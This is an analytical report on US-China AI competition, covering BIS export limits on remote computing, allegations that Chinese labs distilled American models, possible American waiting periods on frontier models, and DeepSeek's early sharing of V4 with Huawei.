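The rule has some exceptions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes one for computing used only for certain commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or posts to show people. The operator has to file with BIS to use this exception. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), warns against assuming that all overseas renting now needs an American licence. Less powerful AI chips fall outside the rule, but it covers Nvidia products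 from the old A100 to the GB300, which include most of what a lab would want for a flagship model.

The same regulation requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the size of the data centre. Buyers headquartered in America are exempt, subject to monthly reporting. The Business Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The rule may therefore reduce the supply of computing there even for customers with no connection to China.

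Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. The rule describes these operators as providing a "significant volume of compute power" but does not define the phrase. According to VOA, BIS said in guidance published on 1 December that some existing operators must have permission by the February date and that it would review requests case by case.

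How strict the rule is in practice therefore depends heavily on BIS's licensing decisions. BIS could approve many of the existing arrangements, or let them lapse by failing to decide in time. A court could also limit the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS appears to be claiming power over a service it used to say its regulations didn't cover. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. That history would help a company challenging the rule.

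BIS nevertheless maintains that the October 2023 restrictions already prohibited this kind of renting. If so, operators could be liable for contracts they signed years ago, which gives them a reason to drop Chinese customers before any licence decision.

### The distillation allegations

Distilling a stronger model can give a lab better post-training data, which more chips would not. The reasoning behind the stronger model's answers is especially valuable because the new model can learn to imitate the method as well as the result. American companies therefore often hide some of their models' reasoning.

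In September 2026 Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were part of distillation efforts, according to The Business Times. It blamed Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to get at its models' hidden reasoning and had traced part of the effort to people with ties to Moonshot, VOA reported.

Two hundred million exchanges would be a lot of post-training data but very little pretraining data. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach R1's style of reasoning to smaller models. If the 200 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 200 billion tokens, about 1% of the text on which Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5. Distillation on this scale could greatly improve how a model uses what it knows, but it could not replace a large pretraining run.

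Anthropic's figure doesn't show how much any particular Chinese model benefited. It covers several companies, and some of the answers may have been useless or unused. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and the count depends on its own judgement of which traffic was suspicious. OpenAI's accusation is narrower, since it concerns individuals associated with Moonshot who may not have been working on a company project.

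Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for K3's performance. In July, before Anthropic gave its September figure, Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Its statement was about K3 and did not deny ever distilling American models.

In Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies over alleged theft of trade secrets and attributed the companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment. The published remarks don't mention distillation.

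The strongest evidence that distillation matters comes from people close to the Chinese companies. One told Reuters that American safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development, and that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get. If this account is accurate, Moonshot must have been getting something useful from the American models. Its claim about K3 could still be true, because a better architecture and better training data can both improve a model.

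The move to Google and Meta also shows that Anthropic and OpenAI can't stop distillation on their own, because a lab that loses access to one strong model can turn to another. But the new model may be a worse teacher, and the lab has to spend time changing its methods. Distillation is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead. A model can surpass its teacher with further training, but the teacher's answers alone do little to help it do so.

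### Delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

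BIS's rule can explain little of the delay so far, because it took effect only in the month the model was due. The report also makes Chan's distinction between the two limits less clear-cut, because trouble with distillation has apparently delayed a flagship model, not just an intermediate release.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents the computing power it trains on and favours overseas providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, its next major model, Kimi K4, would arrive in about January 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations estimated that it could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

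If K4 came out six months late with the same capabilities, its lag at launch would be six months longer. That would be a large setback, since K3 was only about four months behind at its launch. But Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule would not necessarily cause, because BIS may grant licences and smaller rentals remain possible. These accounts come from unnamed people, and neither company responded to Reuters.

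Moonshot is already looking for alternatives. It has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The rule also applies to data centres in Europe, but the extra licence requirement for the five named countries does not. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

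### Why the limits may not hold Chinese labs back

Chinese labs have kept up surprisingly well with much less compute. American chip controls began in 2022, yet their lag in 2026 is shorter than at its peak in 2024. If training compute alone determined capability, a 25-fold difference would probably have produced a much larger gap. One explanation is that Chinese engineers have become better at using chips because they have fewer of them.

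Z.ai's latest release, GLM-5.4, may be an example. It came out on 23 November and is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai said that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, the company has found a way to make progress while its larger model is late. But this is the company's own claim, and even if it is true, GLM-5.4 could still trail the best American models.

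Efficient designs also help American labs, because Chinese developers publish many of theirs. An American lab with 25 times the compute can apply the same improvement to a much larger training run. Efficiency can reduce the harm from a chip shortage, but it closes the gap only if Chinese labs find improvements faster than American labs can adopt them.

The other explanation for the narrow gap is that distillation has made up for some of the missing compute. In that case the gap should widen as safeguards against distillation improve, even if Chinese engineers are as capable as ever. The effects will be hard to separate because Chinese labs are losing access to American models and rented chips at the same time. Slower progress in small updates would point more to the loss of distillation, while late or disappointing flagships could result from either.

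Another objection is that the controls will speed up the development of Chinese chips. Moonshot had little reason to go to the trouble of training on Chinese processors while it could rent Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, but now it has a strong reason to do so. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Developers that have already adapted to domestic chips will have a head start.

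American policy has been inconsistent on this point. In January, Kessler defended H200 sales to China as a way to strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", and these sales give Chinese developers a reason to keep using Nvidia's chips and software. The November rule does the opposite by making it harder for them to rent those chips abroad.

If Huawei's main problem is production, orders from Moonshot won't quickly increase the supply of chips, though they might bring in money and help Huawei's engineers find faults in their systems. Until production grows, Moonshot would be competing for chips with companies that have worked with Huawei for longer. The self-reliance argument is therefore stronger as a forecast for several years from now than as a reason to expect K4 on time.

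Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers. Triolo thinks this will depend on how much computing Chinese labs can still get from their existing Nvidia chips and on whether Huawei's systems can run reliably for long periods. Chan's test is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on domestic chips. DeepSeek's V4 is not a clear example, given the claim that DeepSeek trained it on banned Nvidia hardware.

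## Whether American limits on American models would hand over the lead

The American lead could also shrink because American labs slow down or stop for a while, by choice or on government orders. The usual argument against such limits is that Chinese labs would carry on as before and, because the delay would be longer than their lag, one of them would end up with the best model. The conclusion follows if those premises are true, but that depends heavily on what the limit forbids and how often it applies.

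### What the US government did in 2026

The strictest limit so far came from the Trump administration, which otherwise opposes slowing down. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it affected the company's research as well as its sales. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

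DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how long companies wait to release models.

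None of these limits came close to ending America's lead. The June order lasted less than three weeks and applied to one company. Even if it had still been in force when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro would have been ahead of K3 on Epoch's index. A 30-day government review could delay a release by a month at most, and the lab can keep working on its next model during the review.

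### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants limits that would slow AI development. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He said this did not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), but it does not set a pace for development.

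On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. During that time a lab could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a lab from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept pace. That could delay a lab for much longer than 90 days, but Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be, so nobody can yet calculate how long the delay would be.

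Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either date.

Amodei shares his critics' concern about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants any slowdown to come with chip controls and measures against model theft and distillation, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

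### Sacks's objection and Trump's

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, similarly argued that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, and that the rules would let those companies shut out everyone else, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

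Amodei's plan would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers Sacks's charge. Amodei also wants to keep companies fully liable for harm and let states pass stricter laws. thezvi strongly supports both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company looking only for protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Still, a start-up that reached the frontier would face rules its established competitors had helped to write. But Sacks's charge is about competition among American companies, so it could be entirely correct without a Chinese lab gaining anything.

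Trump makes the argument about China directly. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But a bigger lead weakens the case against a short wait. If Trump's figure were right, American labs could stop completely for three months and still be at least nine months ahead.

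### The wait compared with the lag

Epoch AI measured lags of four or seven months, and CAISI measured eight months for V4 Pro, all shorter than Trump's figure. The table assumes the worst case for the American side, in which the wait stops all progress at American labs while Chinese labs keep advancing at the normal American pace. Each month of waiting then shortens the lead by a month.

| Lag before the wait | Lead left after 60 days | Lead left after 90 days | 60-day waits that use up the lead | 90-day waits that use up the lead |
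|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 2 | 2 |
| 7 months | 5 months | 4 months | 4 | 3 |
| 8 months | 6 months | 5 months | 4 | 3 |

A single wait therefore doesn't hand over the lead at any of these lags, although a four-month lead would become uncomfortably thin.

The setback would also be smaller than in the worst case, because researchers could keep working without the new model. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If AI help doubles the speed of research, losing all of it for 90 days would set researchers back about 45 days. Under Amodei's plan they would still have the previous model, so they would lose less than that.

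This reassurance gets weaker as models get better at AI research. If research went ten times as fast with a new model as with its predecessor, a lab that spent 90 days without the new model would lose 81 days of progress at the new speed. Even then, a lab with a seven-month lead would start using the model four months before a Chinese lab had built one as good.

The delays add up if every new model brings another wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate for safety. That is also shorter than even a four-month lead. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, longer than any of the lags in the table. The argument that restraint favours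 China is much stronger against repeated waits of that length than against a single one.

For American limits to hand over the lead, Chinese labs would still have to build each generation as quickly as American labs would without the waits. If a Chinese lab takes three months longer per generation because it has fewer chips, a 90-day wait only cancels out the American lab's advantage in speed, and the lead stays the same.

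### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

Chinese labs may also slow down when American labs do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, and calls this "drafting". Distillation is one form of it. A follower can also copy methods others have shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

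The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese labs. According to ChinaTalk, it starts with the leading American labs' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power over the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving the Chinese labs about 6.5 months behind, close to the lag Epoch has measured.

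On these figures, a Chinese lab gets about half of its catching up from models that American companies have released. If American labs released new models six months later, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. Thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up, because its labs would have nobody left to follow.

The same figures suggest that a limit on computing power would shorten the American lead less than one might expect. Going from equal compute to a 16-fold advantage takes four doublings, so if those add 13 months to the lead, each adds about three and a quarter. An American lab that gave up half its compute would therefore suffer a one-time loss of about three months of its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

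The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is weak. It relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, which are almost two years old, and the value of distillation may have changed since. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the safeguards keep working, delaying a release would deprive Chinese labs of less, but those labs should also fall further behind whether or not releases are delayed. The worrying case for America is that the safeguards don't matter because Chinese labs no longer need American models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that America's advantage in compute, then about tenfold, was worth one to two years. That advantage would remain even if Chinese labs learned nothing from American models.

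### Delaying a release or delaying research

A lab that holds back a finished model can still use it to write code and run experiments, so its research need not slow down. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that coordinated American delays could slow progress in publicly available models while preserving the American lead, but admits this is speculation. ChinaTalk takes a similar view and thinks the real gap might even widen, because Chinese labs would have less to learn from.

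Delaying American releases could put a Chinese model at the top of the public rankings. Suppose every American lab held its new models for an extra six months and Chinese labs, four months behind, somehow kept up their pace. The best released model would then be Chinese for about two months, although American companies would have better ones in use internally. A business choosing a model would see China as ahead, but a government worried about which country can automate AI research first would not.

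Holding back a release still costs labs money that they need for chips. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by keeping Mythos back from February to June. That lead was presumably over other American labs, which are rarely more than a few months apart. ChinaTalk expects longer delays to hurt American companies' revenue but doubts that all the lost business would go to Chinese companies.

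Amodei's waiting period has nearly the opposite effect, since it restricts research but not sales. If a lab sold access to its new model during the wait, Chinese labs could start distilling it while the lab's own researchers could not use it to build a successor. Delaying the release for the same 60 to 90 days would prevent this, but the lab would lose revenue.

### Whether China would slow down too

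If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead, measured in months, would stay about the same. That ought to appeal to the United States, but Trump and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, have each presented a slowdown as a trick that would benefit the other country. Trump told reporters in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress", and the *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, according to Alberto.

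The American and Chinese governments have put little in writing about AI, and neither one's account of their September summit in Washington commits anyone to limit the training, use or release of a model. China's list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes almost the same measures but uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

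The talks in Shenzhen on 19 November added mostly spoken promises. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which attributes to Xi alone the view that the countries should coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. The White House had not published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared a day or so later. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations", but he gave no details.

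Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI. A country could keep the promise without slowing the training of its next model.

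A real mutual slowdown would require checking what labs do before they release anything. Amodei's plan for American companies relies on outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Chinese labs would have to accept a similar arrangement, and American labs would have to trust it, while their governments accuse each other of theft and of sabotaging trade. An incident channel may help the two governments build some of that trust, but neither could use it to find out whether the other has slowed down.

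## How DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers early access to V4

Chipmakers often receive a new model before the public does so they can make it run fast and correctly on their chips by release day, which is called pre-release optimisation. According to Reuters, DeepSeek let Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers do this for V4 but left out Nvidia and AMD. Huawei's and Nvidia's chips both ran V4 well on the first day. On AMD's chips, V4 was almost unusable at first and took about a month to improve. The head start was short because DeepSeek published the weights, so every chipmaker could start work no later than release day.

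### How a chipmaker prepares for a new model

The chipmaker starts with either the model's weights or a detailed specification of its design. The specification is enough for much of the work, because a multiplication takes the same time whatever the numbers are. Engineers need the weights mainly to check that the model's answers are correct.

They then write kernels, the low-level routines that carry out the model's calculations on the chip. General-purpose software such as PyTorch can run most new designs without special kernels, but slowly, because it does each small operation separately and keeps moving data in and out of the chip's main memory. V4 needed many new kernels because it compresses earlier text in an unusual way, which lets it handle inputs of up to a million tokens. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) describes some of the kernels written for SGLang, a free program for running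 open-weight models. A simple version of the compression step made five trips to memory. SGLang's version makes two and is more than ten times faster than plain PyTorch.

The engineers also have to put the model's numbers into formats the chip can handle. V4 stores most of its weights in a four-bit format, FP4. If all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro, the larger version, took four bits each, they would fill 800 gigabytes. A chip that can't use FP4 needs an eight-bit copy, which takes twice as much memory and twice as long to read.

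No single chip can hold a model of this size, so engineers divide it among many. A mixture-of-experts model divides naturally into its experts, which are blocks of parameters. The model uses only a few of them for each token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of its older V3 and R1 models, plus 32 spare copies, over 144 Nvidia chips, two per chip. Each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back.

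Chips waste time if they sit idle during these transfers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the model, DeepSeek explains how it avoids this by processing the experts in small groups. While the chips calculate with one group, they are already sending the data for the next. This made V4 1.5 to 1.73 times faster in general use than a good conventional version. The transfers cost no extra time as long as

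C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

Here C is the number of operations a chip performs per second, and B is the number of bytes it can exchange with other chips per second. For each token and expert, the chip does 6hd operations and exchanges 3h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent a token between layers and d is the inner width of an expert. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 in V4-Pro. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second therefore needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes a second, and would gain little from a faster one.

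Checking the outputs is tedious but important, because a faulty kernel may produce nonsense without crashing. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes such a fault in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own program for running models. One of its kernels assumed that h was 4,096, but in V4-Pro it is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch and left the kernel unchanged. For more than a week, anyone who ran V4-Pro on the default settings got corrupted text. Shan, Quilici and Chen, who work at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, eventually fixed the fault themselves.

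Finally, the chipmaker adds its kernels to the programs customers use to run models, such as SGLang and vLLM, and publishes recommended settings. If all goes well, a customer can download the model on release day and run it at close to full speed within hours.

### Nvidia's software and Huawei's

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, has long been the standard for AI work, so developers usually write and test their kernels on it first. Huawei began publishing the source code of its equivalent, CANN, in August 2025 to attract more developers.

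Moving a kernel from one platform to the other requires more than translating the code, because the chips divide the work differently. Shan and colleagues explain that Huawei's Ascend chips have separate cores for multiplying matrices and for other arithmetic, and that each kind can run its own program. The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest generation, also has a small general-purpose processor for planning the work and a dedicated engine for exchanging data with other chips. To keep all these parts busy, an engineer has to decide what each should do and when.

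DeepSeek made this easier by writing many of V4's kernels in TileLang, a language in which the programmer describes a calculation in more general terms and a compiler works out the chip's exact instructions. With a good compiler for each chip, the same code can run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, although engineers still have to tune the slowest parts by hand.

Only Nvidia's software ran DeepSeek's V3 and R1 properly on the day each was released, according to Shan and colleagues. A few weeks of early access is therefore more useful to Huawei than to Nvidia, because Huawei has more catching up to do and fewer outside programmers to help.

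### What Reuters reported

*DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (Reuters, 25 February 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks with V4 and had not given Nvidia or AMD access. This broke with standard industry practice and with DeepSeek's own past practice of working closely with Nvidia's engineers. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, DeepSeek and Huawei did not reply, and Reuters could not determine the reason for the decision.

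Ben Bajarin, who heads the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the effect on Nvidia and AMD would be minimal because most companies don't run DeepSeek's models. He added that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to make software run well on a chip from months to weeks.

The report describes the position in late February, when people expected V4 at any moment, but DeepSeek didn't release it until 24 April. Huawei may therefore have had access for much longer than several weeks, and DeepSeek may have given Nvidia access in the meantime. The SGLang developers had V4 running on several generations of Nvidia chips at launch, and they thank DeepSeek for its "Day-0 collaboration". They don't work for Nvidia, but their thanks suggest that DeepSeek helped them prepare V4 for Nvidia's chips.

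### The Blackwell allegation

In the same Reuters report, a senior Trump administration official made the more serious claim that DeepSeek had trained its latest model in mainland China on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. That would appear to violate American export controls. The official said the cluster was in Inner Mongolia, according to PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access*.

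The official also said DeepSeek might remove technical signs that it had used American chips, and that it planned to claim it had trained the model on Huawei's. That prediction has come only partly true. DeepSeek did not disclose its training chips when it released V4, according to The Standard's *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology*. But Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei's statement and the official's could both be true, because DeepSeek could have used different chips for different models or stages of training.

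The allegation is plausible in scale, because a smuggling network could conceivably supply enough chips. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That training takes 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. About 3,100 H100s could do it in three months at 40% of their maximum speed. A Blackwell chip is a little more than twice as fast, so about 1,400 would be enough, which is a small cluster by American standards.

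None of this shows that the official's claim is true. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Reuters could not learn how the official got the information. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether they were subject to export bans.

### How V4 ran on release

DeepSeek published the weights of both V4 models on 24 April, calling the release a preview. Its English release note, DeepSeek (2026), does not mention chips. In the technical report, DeepSeek says it tested its method for hiding transfers on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. It also published the CUDA version of the kernel that implements this method, giving Nvidia's customers some of the hardest code for free, although it had reportedly denied Nvidia early access to V4.

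SemiAnalysis tested V4-Pro on as many chips as it could from the first day. SGLang and vLLM worked well on Nvidia's chips almost immediately, but Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM did not. Huawei's software also worked, and part of DeepSeek's official API ran on Huawei chips from the start. AMD's MI355X generated only one or two tokens a second for each user, which is slower than most people read. The FP4 version didn't work on the AMD chip, so the testers used an eight-bit one. By comparison, SGLang's developers measured 199 tokens a second for a single user on eight of Nvidia's B200s.

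Every chip whose performance the public could track got faster over the next few weeks. The AMD and B200 figures below come from Shan and colleagues, and the GB300 figures come from PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*.

| Chip | At launch | Later | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 1–2 tokens a second per user | Far higher total output after 26 days | More than 100 times |
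| Nvidia B200 | 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt | Nearly 500,000 by 5 June | About 1.7 times |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,200 tokens a second per chip | 11,200 in June | About 5 times |

The GB300 result overstates the effect of tuning alone because the June figure, unlike the April one, includes multi-token prediction, a technique in which the model drafts several tokens at once and then checks them.

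These gains give a rough upper limit on what Nvidia lost by not having early access. Engineers normally keep improving a model's speed after its release, whether or not they saw it beforehand, so early access would have brought forward only part of the improvement. AMD may have lost more, but its lack of access can't fully explain its bad start. Nvidia reportedly had no early access either, yet its chips did well because many outside programmers already work on CUDA.

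According to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, Huawei credited its results to working with DeepSeek before the release. Other Chinese chipmakers also benefited. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that several had V4 running on release day, whereas getting a new model to run on chips other than Nvidia's had usually taken months.

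It is harder to say how fast V4 ran on Huawei's chips. Zero Future Tech's *DeepSeek V4* gives 4,700 tokens a second for each Ascend 950, and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support* gives about 3,500 for each Nvidia Blackwell chip at launch. These figures don't show that Huawei's chip was faster, because they may come from different conditions, and a chip's total output depends heavily on how quickly each user gets an answer and how long the inputs are. Huawei also times each step of the model instead of each token, and with multi-token prediction one step can produce several tokens.

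A chip shortage probably held V4 back more than any lack of tuning. DeepSeek said V4-Pro's capacity would remain limited until Huawei shipped large numbers of its Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year. Meanwhile, it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash.

### What a four-week head start is worth

This illustration uses round numbers loosely based on the measurements above. Suppose two chips each cost $3 an hour to run and can generate 1,000 tokens a second once their software is fully tuned. The first chip's maker had early access, so the chip runs at full speed on release day. The second chip starts at 600 tokens a second, since the B200 began at roughly 60% of its June speed, and improves steadily to 1,000 over four weeks.

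On release day, a million tokens cost $0.83 on the tuned chip and $1.39 on the untuned one, so a hosting company charging $1 for that many would profit only on the tuned chip. Over the four weeks, the untuned chip averages 800 tokens a second and produces 20% less in total, a loss equal to 5.6 days of work at full speed.

If the second chip starts at 10 tokens a second, as slow relative to its later speed as AMD's was, a million tokens cost $83 at first. Even if it improves just as steadily, it loses almost 14 days of output. In practice nobody would pay $83, so customers would use other chips until the software was ready, and some might not come back.

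These losses are modest over a model's life. DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro's API users to a newer model on 14 September, 143 days after the launch. Losing 5.6 of those days reduces the possible output by about 4%, and losing 14 reduces it by about 10%. But if DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers the same head start on every flagship model, a competitor would lose a similar share each time. A company choosing chips to run DeepSeek's models for several years would have to take that into account.

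The example also assumes that the two chips are equally fast once tuned. If the untuned chip had twice the potential speed, it would start at 1,200 tokens a second and be ahead from the first day. A head start can therefore decide a sale only if the chips' tuned speeds are fairly close.

### Why publishing the weights limits the advantage

Once the weights are public, a chipmaker that DeepSeek excluded can do the same work that the favoured ones did earlier. AMD's engineers made V4-Pro more than 100 times faster in 26 days. Outsiders can help too, as SemiAnalysis did with Nvidia's faulty kernel. If DeepSeek had kept V4 closed, it would have chosen every chip the model ran on, and AMD would have needed its permission to work on the model.

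Shan and colleagues say that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's chips in mind. If a model's structure suits one chip's memory or connections, that chip may keep an edge after the model is published, for as long as people use it. V4 probably gives Huawei only a small edge of this kind, because its main savings also help other chips. With a million-token input, V4-Pro needs 10% of the memory that DeepSeek's previous model needed to keep track of the text. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950 can both use FP4.

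DeepSeek could also have published the weights but kept its fastest Huawei kernels private. Other users of Huawei's chips would then have had to rely on Huawei's own kernels or write new ones. For several months DeepSeek published more for Nvidia than for Huawei. This changed on 30 September, when it released Huawei versions of six of its programming tools, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026).

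### Why DeepSeek may have done it

The best-supported explanation for why DeepSeek helped Huawei is that it needed chips. It can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and it had tied V4-Pro's price and capacity to Huawei's deliveries. Other companies also needed V4 to run on Huawei's chips. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950PRs before the launch, partly to sell V4 through their cloud services. The chip's price rose 20% within weeks.

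But this doesn't explain why DeepSeek would exclude Nvidia and AMD. Sending them the model would have taken little effort and would not have reduced Huawei's supply. DeepSeek may have seen no need to involve Nvidia, because its own engineers already write excellent CUDA kernels. That would make the decision less of a snub, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek excluded AMD.

Chinese industrial policy may explain the exclusion. Bajarin thought the decision was probably part of a government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. DeepLearning.AI points out that the government had already asked Chinese AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary. Nobody has produced evidence that the government ordered the exclusion, though a company that knows what its government wants may act without an order. But on release day DeepSeek also published CUDA kernels, which run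 on Nvidia chips, and that seems inconsistent with an aim of hurting Nvidia.

DeepSeek may also have been cautious for legal reasons. If the Blackwell allegation is true, the company probably would not have wanted Nvidia's engineers to examine a model that might show signs of training on banned chips. Nvidia also had reason to avoid working with DeepSeek, because in January the chairman of the House Select Committee on China had said that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical help with V3. The legal explanation fits Nvidia better than AMD, since nobody has accused DeepSeek of training V4 on banned AMD chips.

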